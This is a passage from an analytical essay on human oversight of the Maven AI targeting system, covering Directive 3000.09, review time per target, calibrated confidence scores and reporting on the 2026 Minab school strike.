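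Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also sets no minimum confidence. The January 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and realistic testing. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a program that only recommends targets to people does not meet the definition.

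### Maven and the time to check

Maven has grown from a project for sorting drone video into such a program. In February 2024, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg on its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. A targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cut the time he had to check each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. He described his part as "Accept. Accept. Accept." He said this two years before the 2026 war with Iran, so it is not evidence of how anyone approved targets in that war.

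The same report said that people in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. A human reviewer can therefore correct many of the system's errors, but only by examining the proposed targets rather than accepting them all. Suppose one in ten proposed targets is wrong, and the officer spots half the errors when he spends two minutes on each target but only a fifth when he spends 45 seconds. He would let through 1.5 errors an hour at the slower pace and 6.4 at the faster pace.

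Confidence scores could help him use the hour better. Suppose 60 of the 80 proposals have a calibrated confidence of 98% and the other 20 have 66%. The 60 will contain about 1.2 errors and the 20 about 6.8. If he spends 20 seconds on each of the 60 and two minutes on each of the 20, he still finishes in an hour. Even if he catches nothing in the first group, he misses only about 4.6 errors in total. This is the benefit claimed in premise 3, although any score that ranked the proposals in the same order would work as well. The benefit disappears if the system assigns high confidence to wrong answers, as the Air Force program did after its sensor and view changed.

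In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets for the campaign against Iran and ranked them by importance. The US military said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. These figures do not show how long a person spent on each target, because planners may have prepared and checked many of them long before the war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, responded to concerns about AI that month. He said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Having a person make the final decision is consistent with the directive, but the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify whether that person should take 45 seconds or two minutes. The combat-identification experiments suggest that soldiers can use accurate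 information about a system's reliability, but they did not test people at close to this pace.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported that well over a hundred people had died, many of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it, but satellite images from the past decade show a wall separating the two.

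The New York Times reported in March that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible, citing people briefed on the inquiry. According to the newspaper, officers had set the target using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. These findings are weaker evidence than a published investigation because they were provisional and came from unnamed officials.

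Commentators went further and blamed AI, mainly because the campaign used Maven. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Unnamed officials told reporters that people, not AI, were at fault, though officials defending a new system have a reason to say so. None of this reporting shows that a classifier labelled the building or that anyone relied on a confidence score.

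If the preliminary finding is right, the failure resembles the example of the outdated picture. The records may once have described the building correctly, and better calibration would not have updated them. A recent image might have led someone to correct them, as might a rule requiring someone to check a building's current use before any attack.
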